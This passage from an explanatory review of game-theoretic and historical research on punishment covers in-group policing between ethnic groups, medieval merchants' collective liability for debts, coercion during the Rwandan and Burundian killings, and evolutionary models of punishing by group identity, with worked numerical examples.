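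Enforcers can differ greatly in how they punish, even under the same rules. *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups* (Kosfeld and Rustagi, 2015) describes an experiment with real leaders of Ethiopian communities that manage forests in common. Each leader could punish members of a group without being a player in the dilemma. Some leaders punished in ways that favoured equality and high total earnings, and their communities' forests were in better condition than those of leaders who punished indiscriminately. Leaders were not randomly assigned to communities, so well-run communities may also produce better leaders. Since all the leaders faced the same rules in the experiment, the rules alone cannot explain why some punished fairly.

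In the cases from nature, an enforcer who punishes badly usually loses something directly. A plant that starves its best nodules goes short of nitrogen, and a male cleaner who chases an honest partner wastes his own time. But an official may lose nothing by fining the wrong person, and may gain by taking a bribe. Raihani and Bshary suggest that institutions can make punishment more effective by removing the punisher's chance to gain an advantage over the target. A fixed salary would be one way to do this.

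The threat of dismissal is another, and the inequality for a single sanction can be adapted to it. Suppose that an office is worth v per round, that an honest official keeps it from one round to the next with probability w, and that abusing it once brings a gain of a and leads to dismissal with probability d. Honesty pays if

d·v·w/(1−w) > a

If the office is worth 1 per round, w is 0.9 and a bribe is worth 2, the chance of dismissal, d, must exceed 22% to deter the bribe. A higher salary lowers the required chance, but never to zero. If voters elect an official once and can never remove them, d is zero, and no salary is high enough to make a bribe unprofitable.

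## Collective retaliation and policing one's own group

People wronged by an outsider often can't identify the individual responsible. If a stranger cheats a merchant at a fair, the merchant may recognise only the stranger's accent, so he can retaliate only against the stranger's town. Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, model groups in this position. They point out that ethnic groups live together peacefully far more often than they fight, and ask what keeps quarrels between individuals from spreading.

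### The matching game

The model has two groups of equal size. In every round, each player meets one other player, who is an outsider with probability p and otherwise a member of the same group. The two play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each decides whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns a, which is more than 1, and the cooperator loses b. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

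Fearon and Laitin use a = 1.1 and b = 2 in their main example. Cheating a cooperator then gives the cheat an extra 0.1 and lowers the victim's payoff by 3. A payoff one round ahead is worth δ = 0.95 times as much to a player as the same payoff now.

Players know how every member of their own group has behaved, including towards outsiders. But they cannot tell outsiders apart, so they cannot hold a grudge against a particular one.

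Within a group, individual members can punish a cheat. In a simple version, whoever meets him in the next round defects while he cooperates, so he loses 2 instead of earning 1. If he refuses to cooperate, he faces the same punishment for another round. That leaves offences against outsiders, and Fearon and Laitin describe two ways to deter them.

### One offence ends relations

In a spiral equilibrium, everyone starts by cooperating with outsiders. Once anyone defects against an outsider, all members of both groups defect against members of the other group for a fixed number of rounds, then start cooperating again. Dealings within each group go on as before.

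The threat is credible because players lose nothing by carrying it out. A player who expects an outsider to defect earns 0 by defecting too and loses 2 by cooperating, so there is no second-order free riding.

Whether the threat deters anyone depends on how often the groups meet. An offender gains a − 1 at once. If relations never resumed, he would lose 1 in every later round in which he met an outsider, which happens with probability p. That loss is worth pδ/(1−δ) to him today, so he will not cheat if

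p ≥ (a−1)(1−δ)/δ

In the example, p must be at least 0.0053, or about one meeting in 190. A temporary breakdown deters cheating only if there is more contact than this. With p = 0.05, a breakdown of three rounds is enough if nobody ever makes a mistake. People who hardly ever deal with the other group lose almost nothing if relations end, however much the breakdown would hurt others.

### The offender's own group punishes him

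Under in-group policing, members of the victim's group keep cooperating with outsiders, including the one who cheated, because they expect his own group to punish him. His fellow members treat the offence as if he had committed it against one of them, and defect against him in the next round.

This works however rare contact is, so p has no minimum value. Someone who meets an outsider only once in his life still has to live among his neighbours afterwards, and they will punish him. In this version, the punisher even earns slightly more by punishing, 1.1 instead of 1.

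However, too much contact between groups makes an offender's expected loss too small. He meets his own group only with probability 1 − p, so his expected loss is δ(1−p)(1+b), or 2.85(1−p) in the example. This must exceed the 0.1 he gains by cheating. It must also exceed the 2 he would save by defecting against his punisher, or he will not submit to the punishment. The second condition is much harder to meet and fails once p exceeds 0.30.

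The spiral equilibrium has the same upper limit, because it relies on the same punishment to keep members cooperating with each other. If p were 0.5, the threat of a breakdown might still protect dealings between the groups, but cooperation inside each group would fail. A different penalty would change the limit of 0.30, but any penalty that a group imposes only in its internal dealings loses its effect as p approaches 1.

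### Mistakes

People sometimes defect by accident, because they are drunk or have misunderstood an agreement. Fearon and Laitin consider a case with 100 pairs of players from different groups in each round and p = 0.05. With an error rate of 0.001, the average payoff is 0.9997 under in-group policing and 0.976 under spirals. With an error rate of 0.01, the spiral equilibrium no longer exists.

Only one meeting in twenty is with an outsider, so even a permanent breakdown between the groups would lower the figure by just 0.05. The difference between 0.9997 and 0.976 therefore means that relations are suspended about half the time. If each of the 200 players in the mixed pairs makes mistakes independently, there is an 18% chance in any round that at least one of them will. A single mistake then stops cooperation between thousands of people, whereas under policing it hurts only the victim and,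 later, the person who made it.

Frequent breakdowns also weaken the threat of a breakdown, because a player loses less by causing one now if relations will probably break down soon anyway. By a new calculation from the same numbers, the three-round breakdown that suffices without mistakes has to last six rounds when the error rate is 0.001. At an error rate of 0.01, there is an 87% chance in each round that someone will make a mistake. Relations will then usually break down even if a player doesn't cheat, and no breakdown is long enough to deter him from cheating.

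Bhavnani and Backer (1999), in *Localized Ethnic Conflict and Genocide*, object that a little noise destroys both kinds of equilibrium. In this example it destroys only spirals. Policing at an error rate of 0.01 would still give an average payoff of about 0.997, because each offender's punishment depends on what he did and not on anyone else's mistakes. Policing does require the offender's group to learn about the offence, and Bhavnani and Backer are more convincing when they question the assumption that people know everything about their own group and nothing about outsiders. In Rwanda and Burundi, members of different groups lived close together, dealt with each other often and sometimes intermarried.

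### Sheltering offenders

The equilibrium conditions do not reveal a weakness of in-group policing, because they only rule out gains by one player acting alone. The members of a group could do better by agreeing to forgive anyone who cheats an outsider. Each punishment lowers the offender's payoff by 3 and raises the punisher's by 0.1, so the group loses 2.9. Forgiveness would avoid this loss and let every member gain an extra 0.1 by cheating each outsider he met. The outsiders would go on cooperating, because their strategy is to ignore offences and leave punishment to the offender's group.

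The outsiders therefore need a way to respond to a group that shelters its offenders. They could ask to watch the punishment or to be compensated, and break off relations if neither happened. If they can't observe what happens inside the other group, they could count offences. With 100 mixed pairs and an error rate of 0.001, each group should expect an accidental offence by the other about once in ten rounds. Several in quick succession would suggest that the other group had stopped punishing its offenders.

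A threat to break off relations has much more force against a group than against an individual. In the example, an offender expects to lose only 0.05 per round of suspended relations, but his group has 100 dealings with outsiders every round and would lose 100. The group would lose 2.9 by punishing him, so if it can act together, it would do better to discipline him than to accept even a very short suspension.

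Nakao and Chai (2011), in *Criminal conflict as collective punishment*, argue that avengers attack the offender's whole group mainly because fear of a feud makes people restrain their own members, whom they can watch and ostracise more easily than outsiders could. They quote a report on the Nyakyusa of Tanzania, among whom a husband pursued the man who had committed adultery with his wife, but might kill anyone from the man's village if he could not find him. This often led to war between the villages. The adulterer's neighbours therefore had good reason to get rid of men like him, and villages could banish thieves and adulterers for bringing misfortune on their fellows.

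Nakao and Chai consider two other explanations for collective revenge. The first is that the avengers do not know who the culprit is. But groups have also taken revenge on a whole community when they did know. Nor do people attack all tall people when a tall man commits a crime. The policing explanation can account for this, since tall people have no means of controlling each other. The second explanation is that the avengers want to hurt the culprit through people he loves. Nakao and Chai found only one clear example, among Native Americans, in which the victim's family chose the murderer's dearest friend as their target.

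They collected their examples to illustrate the argument, so the examples don't show how often feuds make groups police themselves. A village might also banish a thief because he steals from his neighbours, rather than because it fears retaliation from another group. The Inuit near Point Barrow are a better example because, according to the ethnographic report, they withdrew support from troublemakers, and sometimes expelled them, to avoid being drawn into disputes.

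### When victims know the offender

If players could recognise individual outsiders, the victim's group could stop cooperating with the offender alone, so a mistake would not disrupt everybody else's dealings. With three rounds of exclusion and an error rate of 0.001, the average payoff would be about 0.9998, slightly higher than under policing. The offender's group also could not protect him by refusing to act.

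However, recognition does not help if contact is rare. An offender whom all outsiders avoid loses the same amount as he would in a general breakdown, so the minimum value of p is the same. Fines on identified outsiders, as in the two-group public goods game, can be heavier than a lost opportunity to trade, but somebody has to pay to impose them. Where contact is rare, it may be more useful to tell the offender's own group his name, so that it can punish the right person and the victims can check whether it has.

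A victim may also know who wronged him but be unable to reach him. The Nyakyusa husband knew who the man was, but the villagers were in danger because the man might have fled. Their ability to find or expel him was more useful to the husband than any further information.

### Many groups and overlapping identities

Spirals become less effective with more than two groups. Suppose one meeting in twenty is still with an outsider, but the outsiders belong to ten equally common groups. A player then meets a member of any given outside group only once in 200 rounds, or with a frequency of 0.005. This is just below the minimum of 0.0053, so he would cheat that group's members even if they never cooperated with his group again. The other nine groups could join the boycott, but they would have to hear of the offence and agree about it. In-group policing doesn't need this alliance, because the offender's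 own group punishes him in the same way whichever outsider he cheated.

When two groups differ in size, members of the smaller one meet outsiders more often. If 45 mixed pairs form between a group of 900 and a group of 100, members of the majority meet outsiders 5% of the time and members of the minority 45% of the time. The majority can police its members with the one-round punishment above, but the minority cannot, because nearly half of an offender's dealings are with outsiders, who won't punish him. The minority has far more to lose if cooperation between the groups breaks down, though, so the threat of a breakdown may restrain its members instead.

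Fearon and Laitin expect small groups to develop policing more readily than large ones. This makes sense to the extent that people in a small group know what the others have done. It is less convincing for a small minority whose members work mostly with outsiders, unless they still depend on each other for marriage, credit or something else that outsiders can't provide.

People also belong to more than one group. If a weaver cheats a weaver from another clan, other weavers may know both men, and they can punish the offender without involving either clan. Policing within a trade or other shared group can therefore extend to some dealings between people from different clans.

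They can also create uncertainty about which rule applies. The weavers may think they have settled the matter, while the victim's clan treats it as an insult and breaks off relations. Before deciding whether to cooperate, players would have to guess which identity the others will act on, which may change with the situation. More links between groups need not make peace more likely, and *Interethnic conflict and the potential dangers of cross-group ties* (Larson, 2016) finds in a network model that certain ties between groups make it strictly less likely. Programmes that encourage contact between hostile groups may therefore need to consider who is meeting whom.

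### Merchants who answered for each other's debts

Medieval merchants combined collective retaliation with policing by the offender's own group. In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, the economic historian Greif (2006) calls this arrangement the community responsibility system. If a merchant from Pisa failed to repay a loan in Florence, the Florentine court could seize the goods of any Pisan in the city. The court returned the goods if Pisa paid compensation, and Pisa could then recover the money from the debtor.

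The court in each city served its own merchants and was not impartial. Greif argues that collective liability worked because of this partiality, since a court serving all its merchants would not let one of them keep money he had borrowed and refused to repay if the others would lose access to a valuable market.

In his model, borrowers travel to the lenders' city, and a given borrower and lender never expect to meet again. Lenders do not know how borrowers have behaved before. Without communities, nobody lends, because a borrower in his last trading period has no reason to repay, and only he and the lender would know about an earlier default.

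Adding a court to each community changes this. Suppose that a borrower earns 1 if he repays a loan of 10 with interest of 1, but 11 if he keeps the money. If he defaults, the lender complains and the lenders' court checks the claim, which costs them 2 in total. The lenders' court then seizes the goods of all borrowers present and demands 13 to cover the loan, the interest and these costs. The borrowers' court spends 1 checking the claim itself, pays the 13 and fines the offender 14. He ends up with −3 instead of the 1 he would have earned by repaying, even if he was about to retire.

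The borrowers' court has to find this worthwhile. If 100 merchants each earn 1 per period in the other city, one more period of trade is worth 100 to the community, and the dispute costs 14. The older merchants may have no future trade to lose, but the court also represents the younger ones. But if all 100 borrowers defaulted together, the community would owe about 1,300, so its future trade would have to be worth much more to prevent a collective default.

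The lenders' court must also prefer further trade to keeping the goods it has seized. If both conditions hold, the threat is enough, and in the basic model nobody defaults or loses goods.

Real courts could disagree about whether a debtor had paid. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice asked the Florentine court to retaliate against Pisa for money that she said a dead man's heirs owed her. Pisa refused to pay, and Florence granted her request. Retaliation in such a case may punish a city that believes its member is innocent, but the alternatives are worse. Florentines could profit from false claims if Pisa paid whenever Florence complained, and Pisa would have no reason to make its debtors pay if Florence accepted every denial. Suspending trade hurts both sides, so it discourages both false claims and false denials, and it can end after a while even if nobody pays.

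This is the spiral equilibrium with a chance to settle each offence before relations break down. In Fearon and Laitin's example with an error rate of 0.001, relations were suspended about half the time. If the groups settled nineteen out of twenty offences, six-round breakdowns would take up only about 5% of the time.

Greif has plenty of evidence that cities used the system. Of the 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties up to 1300, 33 mention it, and records from 1280 to 1298 contain 36 cases of dispute, confiscation or suspended trade. Even students at Bologna, who had no part in the loans, asked for immunity from it in 1155. Towns also had rules for policing their own members. Charters for Pontefract in 1194 and Leeds in 1208 required a defaulter to compensate any fellow townsman whose goods had been seized because of him. If he refused, the town could confiscate his property and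 expel him.

These records are weaker evidence that long-distance lending depended on collective liability. Merchants may also have relied on family ties or personal reputation, and Greif acknowledges that the importance of other arrangements is still unknown. The most suggestive case comes from the Champagne fairs, the main international fairs of the period. The king of France had given royal officials legal authority there, but in 1326 he decided that this had reduced trade, and he brought back collective liability. Trade at the fairs may have fallen for other reasons, however.

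Cities also limited retaliation. A Florentine statute of 1325 allowed it for lost goods, extortionate taxes or detention, but not for bodily harm, where it might have started a feud. By then, foreign merchants usually had a month to leave before Florence seized any goods. Greif's model can explain this leniency. A court might need to hold goods to make the other city pay when trade was small, but once trade had grown, the threat of losing it was enough, and seizing goods would only have wasted them.

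### The end of collective liability

According to Greif, the growth of trade eventually undermined the system. In larger towns, people no longer knew all their fellow merchants, and it became easier to lie about where one came from. At the fair of St Ives in 1275, creditors from London tried to hold some Leicester merchants liable for Thomas Coventry's debt. The merchants denied that he had ever belonged to their community. Coventry then turned up, admitted that he was from Leicester, and sued the Londoners for a false accusation. They replied that the court had no authority over them.

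They could say this because London had obtained an exemption. Since the 1130s, London had been able to seize other people's goods, but its own merchants did not answer for each other's debts. London's community therefore had less reason to discipline them. Other towns could still refuse to trade with London, but few could easily do without that trade.

Rich merchants had the most to lose from collective liability elsewhere too. They could borrow on their own reputations, and they had goods abroad that a foreign court might seize over a poorer townsman's debt. When such merchants gained control of Florence, the city signed treaties to move away from the system, and in 1279 it agreed with Venice, Genoa and many other cities to abolish it. An arrangement that benefits a group as a whole can still collapse because some powerful members would do better without it.

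England formally abolished collective liability for debt in 1275. According to a statute of 1283, lenders were becoming poor because no law let them recover their money quickly, so the replacement was evidently not ready in 1275. Old practices persisted, and 55 of the 159 surviving letters on economic matters that London's mayor wrote between 1360 and 1370 still refer to them. The result could be worse where no strong state could take over. Creditors in Germany hired feudal lords with private armies to make a community pay, and Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433.

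Courts may also have helped to drive out the older system. Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, find that communities and courts suit different kinds of transaction, but that courts make community enforcement less effective. They attribute the shift to state courts partly to better ships, which changed what merchants traded and the risks they took. On this view, the old system could have declined even if towns had stayed small enough for everyone to know each other.

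### Punishing members who keep the peace

A group that can punish its members for attacking outsiders can also punish them for refusing to attack. Fearon and Laitin recognise this danger but do not model it. Bhavnani and Backer model it in simulations based on the mass killings in Rwanda and Burundi.

In their model, one group is in power and receives reports of violence against the other. Its members differ in their willingness to kill, x, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the violence is local, x is also the probability that a person attacks. If it is national, those who refuse face a probability m of being killed by their own side, and the probability of attacking rises to x + (1−x)m. This threat affects moderates more than extremists. With m = 0.5, the probability of attacking rises from 20% to 60% for someone with x = 0.2, but only from 90% to 95% for someone with x = 0.9.

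Members of the other group may fight, stay where they are or flee, depending partly on what they expect their neighbours to do. An episode lasts up to 20 events, each with a new sample of 500 people from either group. On average, 2,677 people die per episode when m is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Deaths rise by 14% if m is always at least 0.5, and by 24% if it is always at least 0.75.

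Much of this follows directly from the assumptions. By the formula above, the average probability of attacking during national violence is 75% in the basic version. It rises to 87.5% when m is at least 0.5 and to about 94% when m is at least 0.75, increases of 17% and 25%, which are close to the increases in deaths. The simulation shows how sanctions of a given strength would affect the killing, but not why people would enforce them.

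False information had a larger effect. When each member of the group in power had a 25% chance of mistaking local violence for national violence, deaths rose by about 80%. Trust between the groups made violence more intense at first, because people did not flee, but the violence usually ended sooner. Distrust led to longer episodes and more deaths in total.

Bhavnani and Backer give historical evidence of such coercion. They cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 moderate Hutu were killed in Rwanda in 1994 for refusing to take part in the genocide of the Tutsi, and they describe similar threats against Tutsi in Burundi in 1972. We cannot infer from these figures how many of the killers would have held back if free to refuse.

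In Fearon and Laitin's game, outsiders have power over a group that shelters its offenders only because the group could lose future dealings with them. A group that means to destroy the other has no such dealings to lose, so threatening to break off relations does not deter it. Its ability to discipline its own members then makes it more dangerous.

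## Whether selection favours punishing by group identity

The models described so far fix whom each group punishes. In Feng and colleagues' public goods game, cooperators fine only outsiders, and under Fearon and Laitin's in-group policing, each group punishes only its own offenders. If players could copy these rules from one another, they might come to punish outsiders, insiders, everybody or nobody.

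Feng and colleagues do not let these rules compete, but their payoffs imply the outcome. Suppose two groups of equal size play in working groups of five, punishing a defector costs 0.2, and one player in ten defects in each group. A cooperator who fines every defector expects to lose 0.08 per game by punishing. One who fines only outsiders, or only insiders, expects to lose 0.04, and one who fines nobody loses nothing. All of them get the same return from the pool. "Punish only outsiders" therefore spreads against "punish everyone", but only because it involves less punishing, and "punish nobody" spreads against both.

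If one group has more defectors, punishing costs least when it targets defectors in the other group. With 15% defectors in A and 5% in B, a member of A pays 0.06 to fine insiders and 0.02 to fine outsiders, and the reverse holds for a member of B. Both groups would therefore drift towards fining defectors in B. For a targeting rule to spread for a reason other than low cost, the punisher must benefit from fining those particular people.

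### Tags that decide whom to help

Most models in which group identity guides behaviour are about helping. Each individual has a visible tag, such as a colour, and can treat partners differently depending on whether their tags match. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) uses the four standard strategies from a model by Hammond and Axelrod: cooperate with everyone, only with those who share one's tag, only with those who have a different tag, or with nobody.

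In Hammond and Axelrod's simulations, tagged individuals on a lattice played prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours, and those who did well left more offspring. By the end, about 75% cooperated only with neighbours who shared their tag, and 15% cooperated with everyone. Most neighbours were clones of one another, so a matching tag was also a sign of close kinship. The result may owe as much to relatives helping relatives as to group identity.

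Zhang and colleagues use a different game, update rule and landscape. Their players play the snowdrift game, in which two people benefit from a job that either could do, and doing it alone is better than leaving it undone. Players copy an opponent's strategy with a probability that rises with the difference in payoff, on a lattice where some sites are permanently empty. With many tags, a small payoff loss from cooperating, and empty sites that were not too clustered, unconditional cooperators did well at the expense of players who favoured their own tag.

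A simple calculation for a well-mixed population suggests why the number of tags matters. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, mutual defection gives 0, and cooperating with a defector gives 0.9. If everybody cooperates only with their own tag and there are two equally common tags, each player's average payoff is 0.5, while an unconditional cooperator would average 0.95. With ten equally common tags, the averages are 0.1 and 0.91. When few others share their tag, players who favour it end up in mutual defection in most of their meetings.

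None of these strategies includes a fine. Refusing to help an outsider saves effort, but fining one takes effort, and tag models of this kind contain no reason to make that effort. They can explain why people might cooperate less with outsiders, but a rule for punishing outsiders can't evolve in them.

### Meeting the same people again

A punisher can benefit if the target behaves better when they next meet. In the earlier example, where punishing cost 0.2 and half the targets reformed and added 0.6 per round, the punisher gained overall if the probability of meeting again after each round was above 0.4. Suppose that probability is 0.8 for a villager and an insider, but 0.2 for a villager and an outsider. Punishing the insider then brings an expected 1.2 and punishing the outsider only 0.075, which is less than the cost, so selection would favour punishing only insiders.

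Punishing only the other group could be worthwhile instead if managers deal with the same staff every day and seldom depend on another manager's effort. Group identity matters here only because it helps predict how long a relationship will last. Migration makes it a less reliable predictor, because insiders may leave. If the insider above had a 50% chance of moving away after each round, the probability of another meeting would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and punishing would no longer be worthwhile.

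Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, simulate the evolution of this kind of punishment. Each agent inherits two separate probabilities, one of cooperating by default and one of punishing a free rider. A punished free rider cooperates from then on, but only when somebody who has punished him is present. Agents who never punish therefore miss part of the benefit, because they gain from his cooperation only when one of his punishers is in their group. Agents can also punish only some of the time, so a large group doesn't waste effort by having everybody punish the same free rider.

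In simulations by Krasnow and colleagues, punishment and cooperation evolved easily through selection between individuals, in groups of 5 to 25. It helped if agents took part in several overlapping groups instead of staying in one for life, because punishers then kept meeting free riders they had not yet reformed. Movement between groups can therefore favour punishment if people move within a circle small enough that they meet again, but permanent departure works against it. Krasnow and colleagues did not give their agents group labels or let them punish cooperators, so they did not test whether punishing by group identity would evolve.

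### Neighbours and neighbours' neighbours

On a network, people can choose whom to punish by their position. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) models players on a square lattice, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbours. Players cooperate or defect, and either punish defectors or do not, which gives four strategies. From time to time a player compares payoffs with a random neighbour and is likely to copy one who is doing better. In one version punishers fine their neighbours, and in the other they fine the sixteen players one step further out, who may be harming those neighbours.

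Whether punishing the outer ring or direct neighbours produces more cooperation depends on how much payoff the punisher gives up. In a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, a lone defector gets 1.2 and the victim loses 0.2, cooperation disappears without punishment. With a fine of 0.2, punishing the outer ring produced more cooperation than punishing direct neighbours if the punisher lost less than 0.04 per act, and it eliminated defectors if the loss was below 0.02. Cooperation vanished under outer-ring punishment once the loss passed 0.1, whereas punishing direct neighbours sustained some cooperation up to 0.15.

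Wen and colleagues explain that when punishers fine the outer ring, more of them can reach a pocket of defectors they surround. But these punishers also have up to sixteen targets instead of eight. More punishment would probably help when punishers give up little to impose a fine and hurt when they give up a lot, whoever the targets are. To separate the effect of whom players punish from the effect of how many they punish, one would have to let players fine only eight of the sixteen, or halve both the fine and what the punisher gives up to impose it.

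Each version of the model also has only one kind of punisher, so those who punish nearby never compete with those who punish farther away. Where people live would correspond to group identity only if they lived next to members of their own group, as in a village surrounded by other villages. Even then, the simulations would compare two fixed rules without showing which would spread.

### Fining a whole group for one defector

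An outside authority can give members of a group a reason to punish each other by holding them all responsible. *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (Chen, Sasaki and Perc, 2015) gives the example of a Chinese nature reserve, where officials who detect illegal activity in an area fine every household in the group responsible for that area.

In their model, players form random groups for a public goods game and either cooperate or defect. With probability m, an inspector checks the group and fines every member d if anybody has defected. Each cooperator then punishes the defectors with probability q. Strategies spread by replicator dynamics. In the notation used so far, the cooperators' advantage is

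r/N − 1 + md·x^(N−1) + mq(N−1)[γx − λ(1−x)]

The term with d is the effect of the collective fine. Cooperating spares a player this fine only if everyone else in the group also cooperates, which happens with probability x^(N−1). In a group of five, this probability is 66% when nine players in ten cooperate, but 6% when half do. If anyone else in the group defects, the player is fined either way, so the fine gives them no reason to cooperate.

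The formula shows that full cooperation (x = 1) is stable when md + mq(N−1)γ > 1 − r/N. Full defection is always stable. In new calculations from the model with N = 5, r = 3, d = 1, γ = 1, λ = 0.3 and q = 0.5, inspectors must check more than 13% of groups for full cooperation to be stable. If they check half, the tipping points are as follows.

| Sanctions in use | Share that must cooperate at the start |
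|---|---|
| Collective fine only | 95% |
| Punishment by other members only | 54% |
| Both | 51% |

Cooperation comes mostly from members punishing each other. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that more frequent inspection, which also triggers this punishment, helps much more than a heavier collective fine.

In the model, groups of intermediate size do worst. With the same numbers, the share needed is 44% in groups of four, 53% in groups of six and 37% in groups of twenty. But in field observations in China, intermediate groups did best. Large groups do well in the model because each cooperator is as likely to punish in a group of twenty as in a group of four, so a defector there faces many more fines. If people in large groups leave the punishing to others, as seems likely, this advantage could disappear.

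The willingness to punish, q, is fixed, so the rule "punish insiders" does not evolve here either. A member who never punished would avoid the cost of punishing, and the collective fine is imposed before punishing starts. The fine could favour punishment if the same people stayed together. Reforming the group's only defector would then be worth 1.1 per round to each of the other members instead of 0.6, because it would also remove an expected fine of 0.5. At a cost of 0.3 and an even chance of reform, punishing him would be worthwhile if the probability of another round were above 0.35, compared with 0.5 without the collective fine.

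### Two populations with opposed interests

*Cooperation in the two-population snowdrift game with punishment enforced through different mechanisms* (da Silva Rocha, 2016) models meetings only between members of different populations, so players can punish only outsiders. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, and mutual defection gives 0. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 − k and the defector gets 1 + k, where k is between 0 and 1. Players copy successful members of their own population. Without punishment, everyone in one population ends up cooperating and everyone in the other ends up defecting. The starting point determines which population cooperates.

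Da Silva Rocha adds punishment in two ways. In one, punishers are a separate type, and defectors can die out in both populations if the share of punishers in each stays above k/γ. With k = 0.3 and a fine γ of 0.5, this threshold is 60%. As in an undivided population, the share of punishers can drift below the threshold once the defectors have gone. In one run where the share in population 2 was too low, defectors grew from 1% of population 1 to all of it.

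In the other version, every cooperator punishes with a fixed probability, and defectors can die out from any mixed starting point. Da Silva Rocha regards this as the more robust mechanism. Much of the robustness comes from excluding cooperators who never punish, so the result is not evidence that selection would maintain the punishment.

In this version, unequal punishment can also determine which population exploits the other. Suppose k is 0.3, the fine is 1 and the punishment cost is 0.2, and cooperators in population 1 punish half the defectors they meet while those in population 2 punish only a tenth. Members of population 2 then do better by cooperating, whatever they expect population 1 to do. Members of population 1 get 1.2 by defecting against them and 1 by cooperating, so all of them end up defecting. Population 1 then punishes nobody, because only cooperators punish. Population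 2 keeps cooperating and punishing a tenth of the defections, because this gives its members an average of 0.68, whereas defecting would give them nothing. In the public goods game, one-sided punishment instead left nobody contributing.

Populations can also disagree about what counts as cooperation. Replicator equations for several populations can represent this by giving each population its own payoffs, and unequal power by differences in size or resources. Suppose that group A prefers one custom and group B another, and that everyone fines companions who follow a different custom. A makes up 70% of the population, people work in groups of five, and each fine takes 0.4 from the person punished and 0.2 from the punisher. If A and B both keep their customs, a member of B works with an average of 2.8 people who follow A's custom, and loses 1.68 from fining them and being fined. The same person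 would lose 0.72 after switching to A's custom.

Members of B therefore keep their custom only if it is worth more than 0.96 to them. Otherwise they start to switch, which increases the pressure on the rest until everybody follows the majority. Groups of equal size face no such pressure, and both customs can last. While both last, people fine only members of the other group, although nobody in the model looks at group membership. An observer could easily mistake this disagreement about norms for a rule of punishing outsiders.

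### Competition between groups

Punishment by members of a group can make almost any behaviour stable. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos and clothing customs as examples, and presents competition between groups as the process that selects the customs that benefit the group. *Model 11* recreates an influential simulation of this by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, which combines costly punishment within groups with mixing and competition between them. Punishers are at little disadvantage in a group where hardly anyone defects, so even modest competition between groups could be enough to maintain them. The theory explains why people might punish insiders who break the group's norms, but it doesn't directly explain why they would punish outsiders.

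It also assumes that punishers aim at defectors. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, add individuals who defect and punish cooperators. Let x_C, x_D, x_P and x_A be the shares in a group of non-punishing cooperators, non-punishing defectors, cooperators who punish defectors, and these antisocial punishers. Everybody receives a baseline of 1 plus b(x_C + x_P) from the public good, and then loses the following:

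non-punishing cooperator: c + γx_A

non-punishing defector: γx_P

prosocial punisher: c + λ(x_D + x_A) + γx_A

antisocial punisher: λ(x_C + x_P) + γx_P

Here γ is what a player would lose if the whole group punished them, and λ is what a punisher would lose if they punished the whole group. Powers and colleagues mostly use b = 0.9, c = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

The simulations draw groups at random from a pool of 500 individuals, with all four types equally common at first. Each type multiplies according to its payoff for T generations. Everyone then returns to the pool, where members of fast-growing groups are more numerous, and new groups form. Individuals mutate with a probability of 1%. With T = 1, cooperation evolves in these conditions:

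| Punishment present at the start | Cooperation evolves in groups of |
|---|---|
| None, or both kinds | fewer than 9 |
| Only of defectors | fewer than 14 |
| Only of cooperators | fewer than 7 |

A contributor gets back b/n in a group of n, which exceeds the cost of 0.1 if n is below 9. Cooperation would therefore spread in groups of seven or eight if there were no punishment, but antisocial punishment prevents it.

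Competition between groups favours cooperation more strongly when groups stay together longer, provided that some groups begin with enough prosocial punishers. The number needed depends on their opponents. Against ordinary defectors, prosocial punishers increase within a group if they make up more than (c + λ)/(γ + λ) of it, or one third. Against antisocial punishers, who punish back, the threshold is 1/2 + c/[2(γ + λ)], or seven twelfths. (Powers and colleagues print 5/12 at one point, which is the share of antisocial punishers at that threshold.) Prosocial punishers who make up 40% of a group earn 0.04 more than ordinary defectors but 0.22 less than antisocial punishers.

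Few groups pass the higher threshold by chance. If a quarter of the pool were prosocial punishers and groups had ten founders, about 22% of groups would start above one third, but only 2% above seven twelfths. Antisocial punishment thus undermines competition between groups by leaving hardly any cooperative groups to win it. The problem gets worse in larger groups, because their composition varies less. When the fine was below 0.4, however, adding antisocial punishers did not change the group sizes in which cooperation evolved.

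Antisocial punishers do no better than ordinary defectors in Powers and colleagues' model. In a well-mixed population they levelled off at about 40%, below the 50% expected if they had no disadvantage, because punishing the few cooperators that mutation produced lowered their own fitness. The model therefore shows what antisocial punishers do if they are already common, but not how they became common. All the punishment takes place within groups, so the model does not cover punishment of outsiders.

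Other simulations let behaviour towards insiders and outsiders evolve separately. In one set, which had 40 groups of 24 people, pairs took turns giving each other money, and each gift doubled in value. A strategy consisted of an opening gift and a response to the partner's last gift. Repeated dealings alone did not sustain cooperation. Generous strategies spread at first, but strategies that answered small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones could then invade, and stingy strategies replaced those. Competition between groups, without repeated dealings, sustained cooperation only if few people migrated, richer groups nearly always won, and the contests took place before migrants carried their gains elsewhere.

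The two together often sustained cooperation even when 16 of the 24 members of each group migrated in every generation. People evolved to give insiders more than they had received from them, and outsiders less. Selection therefore favoured treating people differently by group, even for the same behaviour. But giving less saves the giver money, so this again withholds help rather than imposing a fine at the giver's own expense.

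### When the other group is the enemy

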